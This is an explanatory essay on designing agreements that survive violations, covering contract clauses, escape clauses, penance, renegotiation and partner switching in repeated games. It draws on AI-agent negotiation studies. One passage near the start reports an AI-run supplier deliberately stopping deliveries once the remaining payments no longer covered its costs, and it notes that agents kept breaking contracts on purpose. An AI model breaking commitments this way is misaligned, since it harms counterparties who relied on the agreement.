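| Termination | Payments and deliveries stop | −$170 | +$22 |
| Deduction | The next payment falls from $12 to $7 | −$5 | −$5 |
| Rollover | The next delivery includes a third pasta | $0 | −$2 |
| Substitution | The caterer adds two soups to this delivery | $0 | −$5 |

Termination hurts the customer, who did nothing wrong, and benefits the caterer. The customer saves the remaining $50 but loses three deliveries that it values at $70 each. The caterer gives up the $50 but avoids spending about $72 on ingredients, at average prices. This happens because the customer pays early. If the customer paid $36 after each delivery instead, termination would cost the caterer more than it saved, but the customer could then gain by withholding the last payment.

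AI agents sometimes notice such opportunities. In one game, a supplier run by Claude Opus 5 kept delivering until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredient costs, then deliberately stopped.

The milder clauses work less well after a larger failure. If the caterer missed the whole second delivery, worth $36, the deduction would be capped at the next payment of $12. Substitution would not apply, because the customer must receive at least one of each dish. Under rollover, the caterer would owe four of each dish next time. In this version of the simulation, the largest order allowed is 12 units, and it brings between 6 and 12, so a caterer with no stock could make the double delivery only about 36 percent of the time. A second shortfall in a row counts as a violation, and the customer could then end the contract.

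Parties who combine clauses also need to check how they interact. This contract contains all four, and under it the customer could deduct $5 for the missing pasta and still receive the pasta in the next delivery.

### Clauses that negotiators leave out

Sajja and colleagues had agents run by Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiate 162 contracts. The agents agreed on 159, but none of these provided for deduction, rollover or substitution. In their analysis, the researchers assume that if a contract does not specify what follows a violation, the other party stops for good, so termination is the default.

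On average, parties who tried to keep these contracts had a 90 percent chance of succeeding. About 77 percent of the contracts met the researchers' standard of a 95 percent chance, and 85 percent made both sides better off. The results were much worse when supplies were very unreliable and the goods had a low value to the customer. In those cases, only three of the nine pairings of models negotiated contracts that benefited both sides on average. The researchers calculate that contracts with contingency clauses could have given the parties more with the same reliability.

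Sajja and colleagues then told the agents to be wary of default and to consider adding such clauses. The agents added more of them, but the chance of keeping the contract hardly changed. The researchers note that this contradicts theories of rational contract design. One possible reason is that a clause helps only if it suits the likely failure and the payment schedule, as the missed delivery shows.

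A badly chosen clause can also make a contract worse. Adding only a deduction clause to 30 contracts, without changing the prices, meant that 9 of them no longer benefited both parties, probably because the supplier took on more risk for the same money. Extra clauses did not stop agents from breaking contracts on purpose either.

Parties can ask someone to interpret their agreement instead of writing a clause for every case. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let AI agents negotiate which squares of a board they will cover for each other. In one version, the agents turn the deal into a formal contract. In another, a separate model reads the whole negotiation before each move and decides whether the agreement applies to that move. This handles cases that nobody wrote down, but both sides must accept the model's interpretation.

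### Paying to leave

Contingency clauses work only for events that the parties foresee and can check. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, point out that parties rarely know every event that might matter, and that the possible combinations of events quickly become too many to manage. If only one party observes an event, that party may also lie about it. For example, a caterer could blame spoilage for every shortfall.

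Sandholm and Lesser propose a levelled-commitment contract, which sets a price for each party to leave. A party that pays its price cancels both sides' obligations and does not have to give a reason.

In their example, a firm needs a job done and a supplier can do it, but both may receive better offers later. The firm's best alternative price is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, so it expects to pay 50 elsewhere. The supplier's best alternative offer is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 110, so it expects to earn 55 elsewhere. No binding contract suits both, because the firm would pay at most 50 and the supplier would accept no less than 55.

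Now suppose that they agree on a price of 52.5 and that the firm can leave for 30 and the supplier for 20. The supplier must decide first. The firm leaves if it finds a price below 22.5, and the supplier leaves if it receives an offer above about 87. The results are:

| | Without a contract | With the levelled-commitment contract |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's expected cost | 50 | 45.8 |
| Supplier's expected income | 55 | 61.7 |

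Both gain because each can take an unusually good offer and compensate the other for doing so.

If the firm were certain to stay, the supplier would leave for any offer above 72.5. But there is a 22.5 percent chance that the firm will leave, which would free the supplier and bring it 30, so the supplier waits for a better offer. The contract therefore sometimes survives even when leaving would have been better for the supplier. Sandholm and Lesser prove that levelled commitment can still benefit both sides.

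The penalty for leaving has to fall within a certain range for both parties to gain from the contract. In this example, if the supplier alone could leave, that range would be between 2.5 and about 34. A lower penalty would protect the firm too little, and a higher one would bind the supplier too tightly.

A levelled-commitment contract still ends when one party leaves. But that party has used a right the other side granted, so the other side has less reason to refuse future deals. The model covers a single deal and does not count the value of later ones. Parties in a long relationship may prefer a way to skip one difficult round and then continue.

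### Skipping a difficult round

A government that signs a trade agreement may intend to keep its tariffs low but come under sudden pressure to protect a domestic industry. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, model agreements with an escape clause, which lets a government temporarily suspend its obligations if it accepts a penalty the parties set in advance.

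The donation game shows why this can help. Suppose cooperating always gives the partner 2 and usually costs the player 1, but costs 8 in one round out of ten. With ω = 0.9 and no errors, a player who faces the cost of 8 does better to defect, even if that ends the relationship. Under a termination rule without compensation, the agreement therefore lasts only 3.7 of ten expected rounds, and each player earns 3.3, the same as with accidental violations at a 10 percent error rate.

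An escape clause lets a player skip a round by paying the partner 2. The players use it only when cooperating would cost 8. Their agreement lasts all ten rounds, and each earns 9. They pay even without a court to compel them, because a player who refused would lose later rounds worth 8.1.

If the penalty for skipping a round were less than 1, the players would skip every time, and if it were more than 8, they would never use the clause. Rosendorff and Milner reach the same conclusion for trade agreements. If the penalty for using an escape clause is too small, governments use it so often that cooperation loses much of its value, and if it is too large, they are more likely to abandon the agreement. They also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach, since governments are less afraid of being tied to bad terms.

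In this model, an international institution's main job is to confirm that a government has paid, so that others can distinguish a permitted suspension from cheating. It does not have to force anyone to pay.

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Safeguards lets a government temporarily restrict imports that seriously injure a domestic industry. The government is supposed to offer compensation to the exporting countries affected. If the two sides cannot agree on compensation, the exporting countries can withdraw trade concessions of similar value, though in many cases only after three years.

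### Sanctions that grow with each violation

An escape clause requires parties to know that they are about to miss an obligation, but accidents come without warning. An agreement can handle accidents by setting a light response to a first violation and more severe ones to repeated violations. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom included such graduated sanctions among eight principles she found in lasting institutions for managing shared resources.

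Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, gives an example based on the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players cooperate, each serves one year in prison, and if both defect, each serves two. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves three years. Defecting therefore saves a player one year whatever the other player does. Harré adds a penalty that grows with the player's number of past defections.

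Suppose the penalty is half a year for each past defection. The first defection carries no penalty, the second adds half a year, and the third adds a full year, which cancels the gain from defecting. From the fourth on, defecting makes the sentence longer.

Honest players who make mistakes also collect penalties. At an error rate of 10 percent, a player has defected by mistake about ten times after 100 rounds, so the next mistake would add five years. Harré suggests letting old violations fade from the record. If the recorded number shrinks by a fifth each round, an honest player's record averages about 0.5, which adds a quarter of a year to the penalty for each mistake. A player who always defects has a record of about 5 and receives two and a half extra years each time.

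But fading also helps patient cheats. A player who defects every third round would be penalized only about two-thirds of a year, less than the year gained. Faster fading would make this problem worse, and slower fading would punish honest players more.

ContractSim's rollover clause is a simple graduated sanction. It lets the supplier make up a first shortfall but counts a second consecutive shortfall as a violation. Harré's version of graduated sanctions requires an institution to pay for keeping records and imposing penalties. Extra prison time also harms the violator without helping the victim.

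### Why payments do better than termination

A payment to the victim deters violations without destroying value. At an error rate of 10 percent, players in the standard example average 0.90 per potential round with a payment of 1, the smallest that deters cheating. Under the mildest termination rule that deters cheating, they average 0.69.

Patient players can achieve much the same by transferring future payoffs, as in the folk theorem of Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin. *Relational Incentive Contracts* (Levin 2003) examines parties who can pay each other directly but have no court to enforce their promises.

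If the parties can settle each success or failure with an immediate payment, they do not need to make the future relationship worse. Levin shows that the best agreement can then often use the same terms in every period. A violation changes who pays whom, and the parties continue as before.

Without a court, no party will pay more than the relationship is worth to it. In the standard example, a violator who refused to pay would lose later rounds worth 8.1, so a payment of 1 is well within the limit. Payments can also work in shorter relationships than termination. At this error rate, the payment is credible if the players expect at least about 2.1 rounds, while a termination rule needs about 2.6 to deter cheating.

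The threat of ending the relationship still matters, but it now applies to a refusal to pay instead of to the violation itself.

This solution requires the parties to know who was responsible. Suppose two partners run a project and can see only whether it succeeded. If one paid the other after every failure, the payer would have a good reason to work harder, but the recipient would benefit from failure. No payment between the two can punish both. To punish both, they would have to give money to an outsider, end their cooperation, or suspend it, as Green and Porter's firms do when they start a price war.

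The violator must also be able to pay, and both sides must agree on what happened. When either condition fails, ending the relationship can be part of the best available agreement.

### When the best agreement includes termination

An employer who promises a bonus of 2 for good work, and is the only one who can judge its quality, could save 2 by claiming that good work was bad. To remove this temptation, the agreement must make the employer lose the same amount whether it judges the work good or bad. But the worker must receive more for good work to have a reason to make an effort. So when the employer judges the work bad, the worker must receive less than the employer loses, and the difference must go to neither of them.

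The employer could give the bonus to charity, but ending the relationship has the same effect if the employer loses about as much from that as from paying the bonus. Levin finds that the best agreements in this situation end after poor performance.

Fuchs (2007), in *Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations*, studies the same problem over longer periods. The employer can pay the worker a constant wage and give no feedback until dismissing them. The wage is higher than the worker could earn elsewhere, so the risk of losing the job motivates them to work.

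Fuchs also shows that the employer should not dismiss a worker after a single bad result. When the relationship lasts a fixed number of periods, the best arrangement has the parties destroy value only if every result was bad. When it has no fixed end, the employer can review performance at long intervals, and the loss disappears as the parties become more patient. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce found a similar benefit from delaying reports.

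The problem arises when only one side can see the performance, not merely when only one side knows why it failed. In ContractSim, only the supplier knows whether ingredients spoiled, but a deduction for missing dishes works because both sides can count the dishes. If the deduction depended on how the food tasted, the customer could complain after every meal.

A lack of money creates a different need for termination. In the standard example, suppose a violator can pay less than 1. The payment then provides only part of the deterrent, and the players can provide the rest by ending the interaction after a share of violations, which they choose by a public random draw:

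| Most that a violator can pay | Share of violations that must end the interaction | Payoff per potential round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 12% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 8% | 0.79 |
| 0.75 | 4% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.90 |

Even a small payment is useful because it reduces how often the players must end the relationship. A party with little money could also pay a deposit in advance or accept deductions from later income, as the caterer does. But a deduction is limited by the size of the next payment. In the catering contract, the payment after the fourth delivery is $1, so the deduction clause alone would give the caterer almost no reason to make that delivery in full.

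### Agreements that last one round

Parties can also avoid long promises and make a new binding agreement in every round. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this arrangement a Markov Commitment Game. At each step, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees all the proposals, and decides whether to commit to them. If all the agents commit, the environment makes them carry out their proposals; otherwise, they all choose freely. They start again at the next step.

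In the donation game, two players who each propose to cooperate and then commit earn 1 each. Neither can accept the deal and then defect. If one player proposes to defect, the other can decline and defect too, so the first player gains nothing from the proposal. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of this game and gives both players more than any other equilibrium.

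A promise to cooperate no matter what the other player does would invite defection. Players can avoid this by making their promises depend on each other's, but earlier versions of this approach required them to reveal their whole strategies or even their source code. In a Markov Commitment Game, they reveal only what they propose to do next.

Agents still have to learn to use the mechanism. If one player never commits, the other gains nothing by committing, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a training method in which each agent considers how its proposals affect the others' willingness to commit. In several social dilemmas, agents that learned this way earned more than agents that learned independently, used contracts with payments, or followed a mediator's recommendations.

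Short agreements limit the damage from accidents if the parties are willing to make new ones afterwards. Suppose the players in the standard example still make accidental errors 10 percent of the time but cannot deliberately break a commitment. They would each earn 9 over ten expected rounds, before arrangement costs, compared with 3.3 under a termination rule.

But they would have to arrange ten agreements instead of one. If the players split a cost of 0.25 per agreement, each player's total falls from 9 to 7.75. Short agreements would still be better than a single long one with a termination rule unless arranging each agreement cost more than about 1.26.

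The larger requirement is enforcement, which in the model means that the environment carries out the agreed actions. Software can do this for a transfer of digital money but not for a delivery of food. Everyone must also agree. If each of ten agents independently declined 5 percent of the time, all ten would commit in only about 60 percent of rounds.

One-round agreements also offer little protection when one party must act long before the other. A caterer who buys ingredients this week needs to know that the customer will still want the meals next week, and an agreement that covers only this week's purchase cannot guarantee that.

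## Can a threat to end the relationship be believed if both sides would rather start again?

Many of the agreements above rely on a threat to end the relationship, either after a violation or after a refusal to pay for one. Suppose a player defects in the standard example without errors, and another round is due. Both players would rather start again, because each can then expect to earn 10, whereas neither earns anything more if they part. The victim may therefore not carry out the threat, and a partner who foresees this has no reason to fear it.

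Ray (2006), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, gives an example in which two players meet twice. In each meeting they can earn 4 each by cooperating, but either could then get 5 by cheating. Two other outcomes are stable even in a single meeting. One gives each player 3, and the other gives each player 1. The players could cooperate in the first meeting and then choose the outcome worth 3 if nobody has cheated, or the one worth 1 if somebody has. A cheater would gain 1 in the first meeting and lose 2 in the second. But if the players can talk again before the second meeting, they will prefer 3 to 1 even if somebody has cheated. A cheater then loses nothing in the second meeting, so the players can't sustain cooperation in the first. The chance to talk again lowers each player's best total from 7 to 6.

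### Renegotiation-proof agreements

Economists usually test whether a threat is credible by asking whether either player would gain by being the only one to abandon it. Grim trigger passes this test, because a player whose partner will defect forever only loses by cooperating. But both players could gain if they dropped the punishment together and started cooperating again.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, add a test for such joint departures. They start with a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a plan that covers every possible history and under which no player ever gains by departing alone. The plan is weakly renegotiation-proof if no history leaves both players with lower expected payoffs than some other history would under the same plan. Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, independently proposed the same condition.

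The comparison covers only outcomes within one plan because players who believe they can cooperate after one history should see that they could also cooperate after another. Past behaviour may still determine which player gets more, but it cannot leave both with less than they would get after a different history.

Grim trigger's threat is not credible, because after a defection both players expect nothing if they carry it out and 10 if they return to cooperation. Threatening three rounds of mutual defection has the same problem, since it leaves each player with about 7.3, which is still less than 10. Green and Porter's price wars are open to the same objection because they hurt every firm in the cartel.

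A plan can pass the test and still be bad for both players. For example, a plan in which both players always defect passes because it gives them the same payoffs after every history. Under Farrell and Maskin's stronger version, a plan also fails if, after some history, both players would do better under another weakly renegotiation-proof plan. In some games, no plan passes the stronger version.

### One round of penance

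A punishment that benefits the victim avoids this problem. Van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation with punishments that always benefit the player who carries them out. In the donation game, one round of punishment is enough. The violator cooperates while the victim defects, as under contrite tit-for-tat, and then both return to cooperation.

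With b = 2, c = 1, ω = 0.9 and no errors, the players can expect the following once the next round begins:

| Response to the violation | Violator | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| End the relationship | 0 | 0 |
| Forgive at once | 10 | 10 |
| One round of penance, then cooperation | 8 | 11 |

The violator loses 1 during the penance and then expects 9 from later rounds. The victim gains 2 and expects the same 9. Penance is worth 1 more to the victim than immediate forgiveness, so the victim has no reason to agree to skip it.

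To see when penance deters cheating, compare what a cheat gains and loses. Defecting saves c now. If another round follows, the violator earns −c in it instead of b − c, which is a loss of b. After that, the players cooperate as they would have done anyway. Cheating does not pay if

ωb ≥ c, or ω ≥ c/b.

This is the same condition as for ending the relationship permanently.

The violator must also prefer to complete the penance, which is worth −c + ω(b−c)/(1−ω) in total. A violator who defects instead earns nothing in that round, because the victim is also defecting. The penance is still owed in the next round, so refusing only delays the same payoff and risks the relationship ending first. Completing the penance at once is at least as good as delaying it whenever its value is not negative, which again requires ω ≥ c/b. In the example, the violator expects 8 from completing it at once and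 7.2 from delaying it by a round.

The two conditions coincide because penance is as severe as termination when the relationship is just long enough to support cooperation. At ω = 0.5, the one lost round cancels everything the violator would have gained later. At ω = 0.99, penance lowers the violator's expected payoff from 100 to 98, while termination would lower it to zero. This loss of 2 still outweighs the 1 gained by cheating.

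Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, credit van Damme with the general result that requiring punishments to be renegotiation-proof does not raise the continuation probability needed for cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Early versions of their work had claimed otherwise.

### Where penance is harder to arrange

The Prisoner's Dilemma is unusually favourable because the victim can do very well while the violator does very badly. Farrell and Maskin compare it with markets in which two firms try to share a monopoly profit. If the firms choose quantities, such an agreement can be weakly renegotiation-proof only if each firm gets more than one-ninth of the profit. If they choose prices, each needs almost a third. It is hard to reward the victim while punishing the violator in this case, because the violator can undercut any profitable price the victim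 charges. When price-setting firms are very patient, no agreement passes the stronger test.

Such cases limit what players can agree on, but they rarely rule out efficient cooperation. *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) shows that almost every two-player game has an efficient, weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium if the players are patient enough. *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) corrects a mistake in one of Farrell and Maskin's general proofs by using slightly more demanding conditions. The calculation for the donation game does not depend on that proof.

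Farrell and Maskin doubt that their tests suit larger groups, where some members could make new deals among themselves. A threat to expel a member can be hard to believe for a similar reason, since the remaining members may also lose when the group shrinks. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) nevertheless finds that this threat can support cooperation.

### Errors, disputes and refusals

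Penance also works when both players err, as long as they can see who defected. Suppose that α is 0.1, that a violator who fails to cooperate during penance must try again, and that two violations in the same round cancel out. After a violation by one player, the victim expects 9.3 from penance and 8.4 from immediate forgiveness, so the victim still insists on penance. A player who tries to cheat gains 0.8 but loses about 1.2 in later rounds.

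With these payoffs, penance deters cheating up to an error rate of about 24 percent, only slightly below the limit for a termination rule. It also preserves far more cooperation than termination does.

The rule for simultaneous violations can be arbitrary, as long as both players know in advance who will have to do penance. Farrell and Maskin's plan punishes player 2.

A dispute about blame is more damaging. If each player believes the other defected first, both will defect while each waits for the other to make amends. In the example without errors, a player who gives in at once expects 8, while one who holds out expects 9.9 if the partner gives in a round later, and slightly more than 8 even if the partner takes three rounds. Both therefore have a reason to wait, although an immediate fresh start would give each 10.

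Players who can't agree on what happened would do better to forget the matter, but a cheat could then escape penance by inventing a dispute. Penance therefore requires a record that both sides accept. A termination rule requires less information, because the players only have to agree that a violation occurred.

A violator may also refuse penance in the hope that the victim will give up and forgive. Refusing takes up a round, but forgiveness would then be worth 10 to the violator, so refusing is worth 9 if the victim gives in, compared with 8 for immediate penance. A victim who expects the violator to comply in the next round will keep insisting on penance, since it is still worth more to the victim than forgiving. A victim who thinks the violator will never comply would rather forgive than keep defecting, provided that the violator would then cooperate. The renegotiation-proofness test assumes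 that both players expect the plan to continue, so it cannot determine which of them would give in first.

### When the victim no longer trusts the violator

The victim gains from starting again only if the violator will cooperate. *Reneging and Renegotiation* presents a model in which players distrust the promises of someone who has already cheated. In some games, the model allows much more cooperation than Farrell and Maskin's approach does, but in others it rules out efficient outcomes.

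In the donation game, suppose the victim would forgive one defection and stop after a second. Forgiving gains the victim 10 if the partner is honest and loses 1 if the partner is a cheat who always defects. Stopping is better only if the victim is more than about 91 percent sure the partner is a cheat. In the earlier example, where one agent in ten was a cheat, a first-round violation made the victim sure enough to stop when the error rate was 1 percent, but not when it was 10 percent. The threat to stop is therefore easier to believe when accidents are rare.

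A victim can safely offer penance even if they suspect the cheat will defect again. The victim defects in the penance round, so a cheat who also defects takes nothing from them. A cheat who keeps alternating between defection and penance gets 2 and then −1, an average of 0.5 per round, compared with 1 from honest cooperation. If leaving gives the victim no more than mutual defection would, they lose nothing by offering penance first.

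### Making the threat binding

Players can also make termination believable by giving up the power to stop it, for instance through a contract that ends automatically and bars them from making another. If nobody makes mistakes, they lose nothing by doing this, because the threat deters every violation and they never have to carry it out.

After an accident, the players must carry out a punishment that helps neither of them. At an error rate of 10 percent, each would gain 3.3 by suspending the rule once and then restoring it. The rule therefore has to hold even when both players want to set it aside. It is most useful where penance is impossible, for example because the violator can do nothing of value for the victim or because nobody can establish who was at fault.

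A social norm may take the place of a binding contract. Farrell and Maskin describe a model by Asheim in which any player can insist at any time on returning to the original plan. If two players discuss skipping a punishment, one can pretend to agree, cheat, and then invoke the norm. Because both had departed from the planned punishment, the new violation goes unpunished under the norm. Fear of this trick can stop the players from renegotiating, even when a sincere agreement would help them both.

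### Bargaining after a disagreement

Renegotiation-proofness assumes that players will reach a better agreement if one is available. Miller and Watson (2013), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining*, also model what happens when talks fail. They find that the best play under agreement generally requires worse play under disagreement. An earlier draft, *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, points to strikes and lockouts, in which the two sides destroy value while they fail to agree.

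In this theory, players negotiate at the start of every round and can pay each other. Miller and Watson (2023), in *An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts*, set out its three assumptions:

- If the players agree to return to a payoff that their current plan already makes possible, they do so.
- If talks fail, what the players do next does not depend on who made the last offer or what it was.
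- The players can also agree to switch to the best plan that satisfies the first two assumptions.

After a failed negotiation, players fall back on their last agreement, which can still treat a violator differently from a victim. Suppose that agreement requires one round of penance from the violator in the donation game. The violator would expect 8 and the victim 11, or 19 together. If they cooperated at once, they would have 20 to divide. With equal bargaining power, they split the extra 1 equally, so the violator pays the victim 1.5 and both cooperate.

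Money therefore gives the victim a reason to bargain penance away, but the violator still pays for the breach. The payment deters cheating because it follows nine violations in ten, so a violation costs 1.35 on average and gains only 1. If the violator had all the bargaining power, the payment would fall to 1 and its expected cost to 0.9, too little to deter cheating. The players would then need a different plan. Miller and Watson find that bargaining power can strongly affect how much two players achieve together.

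In this theory, players who can meet again and still value cooperation would resume it at the next negotiation. Failed talks can therefore credibly lead to a temporary stop in cooperation, but not a permanent one.

### Does talking again weaken cooperation?

Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, tested the theory with students at Case Western Reserve University. Pairs played a two-period pricing game. In the first period, they earned 60 points each if both chose a high price, but a player who undercut a partner could earn 114. In the second, they earned 120, 90 or 30 each if both chose the high, medium or low price.

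Undercutting gained 54 points, so the threat of moving from 120 to 90 was too weak to deter it, and only the threat of moving to 30 was strong enough. Players who could talk between the periods had reason to agree on 120 instead of carrying out that threat, so the theory predicts that none of them would cooperate in the first period.

Participants played ten games without messages and then up to ten more with them, each game with a new partner. By the tenth game, only 4 percent chose the high price in the first period. After that, 64 participants could chat freely before each game, and another 76 could chat both before each game and between its periods.

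The second conversation weakened punishment, as the theory predicts. After a partner broke an agreement, 65 percent of victims still chose the high price in the second period, compared with 45 percent when they could not talk again. In 89 percent of these conversations, someone proposed returning to the high price, and 64 percent of those pairs succeeded.

Yet cooperation was higher and steadier when players could talk again. With chat only before the game, cooperation fell for several games and then recovered, reaching 72 percent in the last game. With both chats it never declined, even though by the fifteenth and sixteenth games a player who broke an agreement earned about 35 points more on average than one who kept it.

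Cooper and Kühn think that the players wanted to avoid a rebuke. In 73 percent of cases, the victim rebuked the cheat for cheating or lying, often harshly. One wrote, "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas." The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The 20 participants who received at least one rebuke broke 49 percent of their agreements, and 52 percent after a rebuke, so rebukes did not reform them. The other 56, who were never rebuked, broke only 2 percent, but a group defined that way was likely to consist of honest players, and nobody asked them whether they had feared a rebuke.

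Experiments with fixed messages fit the theory better. Andersson and Wengström (2012), in *Credible Communication and Cooperation*, found that messages before a game raised cooperation significantly less when players could communicate again during it. When Cooper and Kühn replaced free chat with a short list of messages, a second chance to communicate made little difference to cooperation. Players in these experiments could propose a fresh start but could not reprimand a player who had cheated.

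## What changes when a violator can leave and find a new partner?

Most of the threats discussed so far assume that a violator who loses a partner earns little or nothing afterwards, but a violator who can find a new partner may lose nothing. Take the standard example without errors, and let ω now be the chance that a player has another round with either the old partner or a new one. If everyone cooperates with strangers and leaves after a defection, an honest player earns 1 per round and expects 10 in total. A player who defects and moves to a new partner every round earns 2 per round and expects 20, because the victims' only punishment is to end a relationship that the defector was about to leave anyway.

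Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2008), in *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, model a large population in which players without partners meet at random. Either partner can end the relationship after each round, and new partners know nothing about each other's past. A worker who can shirk, quit and find another employer is in this position, as is a borrower who can default and move to another city. The model has no equilibrium in which everyone cooperates in the first round with a new partner.

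Defecting on one partner after another depends on anonymity, which is common online. Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker (2025), in *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts*, cite the file-sharing network Gnutella, which declined as free-riding spread among its users. Berker and Conitzer (2024), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*, write that AI agents such as trading bots may be able to hide their identities more easily than people can.

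### Relationships that start badly on purpose

Leaving punishes a violator only if starting again with a new partner makes the violator worse off. Berker and Conitzer study populations in which all players plan to follow the same sequence of actions with every partner. If a partner departs from the sequence, the player leaves and restarts it with someone new. The sequence can deter serial defectors by beginning with rounds that have low payoffs.

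Fleischmann and colleagues open with an example in which players can cooperate fully, cooperate partially or defect:

| Both players choose | Each earns | A player who defects instead earns |
|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 8 | 17 |
| Partial cooperation | 2 | 11 |
| Defection | 1 | – |

If partners cooperated fully from the start, a serial defector would earn 17 in every round. Suppose instead that new partners both defect in the first round, cooperate partially in the second, and cooperate fully from the third. A serial defector who cheats in the second round earns 1 and then 11, an average of 6 per round. One who waits until the third earns 1, 2 and 17, an average of about 6.7. Both do worse than an honest player, who earns 8 per round from the third round on. Cheating later brings the average closer to 8 but never up to it.

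A shorter opening would fail:

| Opening before full cooperation | Serial defector's best average |
|---|---|
| None | 17 |
| One round of partial cooperation | 11 |
| One round of defection | 9 |
| One round of defection, then one of partial cooperation | Always below 8 |

When players are very patient, each must lose more in the opening than they could gain by cheating. Defecting against a fully cooperative partner brings 17 instead of 8, a gain of 9. Compared with full cooperation, a player loses 7 in the round of defection and 6 in the round of partial cooperation, for a total of 13. Two rounds of defection would also work, but honest partners would lose 14.

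Berker and Conitzer call the opening a hazing period. They prove that the best plan of this kind always has one, followed by a constant, higher payoff forever. Finding the opening that loses the least payoff is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case, but their algorithms solve it quickly when the payoffs are small whole numbers. Fleischmann and colleagues extend the hardness result to plans in which partners act differently, and give a similar algorithm for plans that aim at the highest joint payoff.

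Both partners can benefit from taking different roles. In the example, they could take turns after the opening, with one defecting while the other cooperates fully. Each would then alternate between earning 17 and 0, an average of 8.5. But in some other games, the opening that sacrifices the least payoff reduces one partner's payoff more than the other's.

### Honest partners pay as well

In the donation game, the simplest opening is a few rounds of mutual defection. With b = 2, c = 1, ω = 0.9 and no errors, a player who has finished the opening expects 10 from continued cooperation. A player who defects once gets 2 and then starts again with a new partner:

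| Opening rounds | Value of a new relationship | Value of defecting once and starting again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11 |
| 1 | 9 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 9.3 |

One round is just too short, so partners need two. Every honest player then expects 8.1 from a new relationship instead of 10, even though nobody cheats.

Errors make the opening longer and force players to repeat it. Suppose that the error rate is 10 percent, that every violation after the opening ends the relationship, and that partners ignore mistakes during the opening. The opening must then last three rounds. Partners who cannot leave also need three rounds of mutual defection to deter cheating, but they go through them only after a violation, and each expects a total payoff of about 6.5. Players who can leave must go through them at the start of every relationship, even when both partners are honest, and each expects only about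 5.0.

The chance to leave also limits milder punishments. Without errors, a violator who stays expects a payoff of 8 from one round of penance followed by cooperation. Starting over with a new partner and a two-round opening is worth 8.1, so the violator would rather leave.

A paid apology is easier to sustain. With a 10 percent error rate and a two-round opening, a violator would pay up to about 1.4 to stay with the same partner, more than the 1 needed to deter cheating. Honest players then go through the opening only once and expect a payoff of about 7.5, 50 percent more than under termination. Without an opening, however, the violator would have no reason to pay.

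### When only some players trust strangers

In the model of Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, a population can sometimes avoid having every new partnership begin with defection. Suppose two players earn 55 each if both cooperate and zero if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 60 and the other loses 1. Each player has a 5 percent chance of dying in each round. Trusting players cooperate immediately. Cautious players defect in the first round and cooperate from the second only if their partner also defected in the first.

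Players average about 50 per round if everyone is cautious, but serial defectors can exploit them if everyone is trusting. The two types can coexist when about 88 percent of the players looking for a partner are trusting, and both then average about 54. A trusting player who meets a cautious one loses 1 and leaves. This risk makes a trusting partner worth keeping, and it replaces the opening as the deterrent to starting again.

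The mixture of trusting and cautious players depends on the gain from cheating being small, here 60 instead of 55. In the standard example, cheating doubles a player's payoff. Cautious players then earn more than trusting ones in any mixture, so trusting players would disappear.

Information about a player's past can also shorten the opening. In *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters* (Fujiwara-Greve, Okuno-Fujiwara and Suzuki, 2008), players who have reached the cooperative stage can write a reference letter for their partner. New partners cannot verify the letter's contents, but its existence alone shortens the opening and raises payoffs, because a player who can show a letter must have completed an opening with someone.

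### Out-for-Tat

The restart model assumes that players leave a partner who defects. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) defines this rule, Out-for-Tat, as staying if and only if both players cooperated, and compares it with three others: staying only after both defected, always staying and always switching.

*Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* cites an earlier paper, by Vanberg and Congleton (1992), in which a similar strategy did better than tit-for-tat in tournaments like Axelrod's. It also points out that leaving protects players from an unforgiving partner. A player who defects by accident against grim trigger can never restore cooperation with that partner, but can start again with another.

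Leaving can deter defectors even without an opening, because players who cooperate keep their partners and stop looking for new ones. Suppose partnerships in the standard example last ten rounds on average unless somebody leaves, and every player either follows Out-for-Tat and cooperates or always defects. If a third of the population are defectors, they make up two-thirds of the players looking for a partner. A defector then finds a victim one time in three and averages 0.67 per round, the same as a cooperator.

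Defecting earns more than cooperating when less than one-third of the population defects, and cooperating earns more when the share is between one-third and two-thirds. A population that starts with less than two-thirds defectors therefore settles at one-third. In this calculation, Out-for-Tat sustains cooperation but does not eliminate defectors, and every player earns a third less than in a fully cooperative population.

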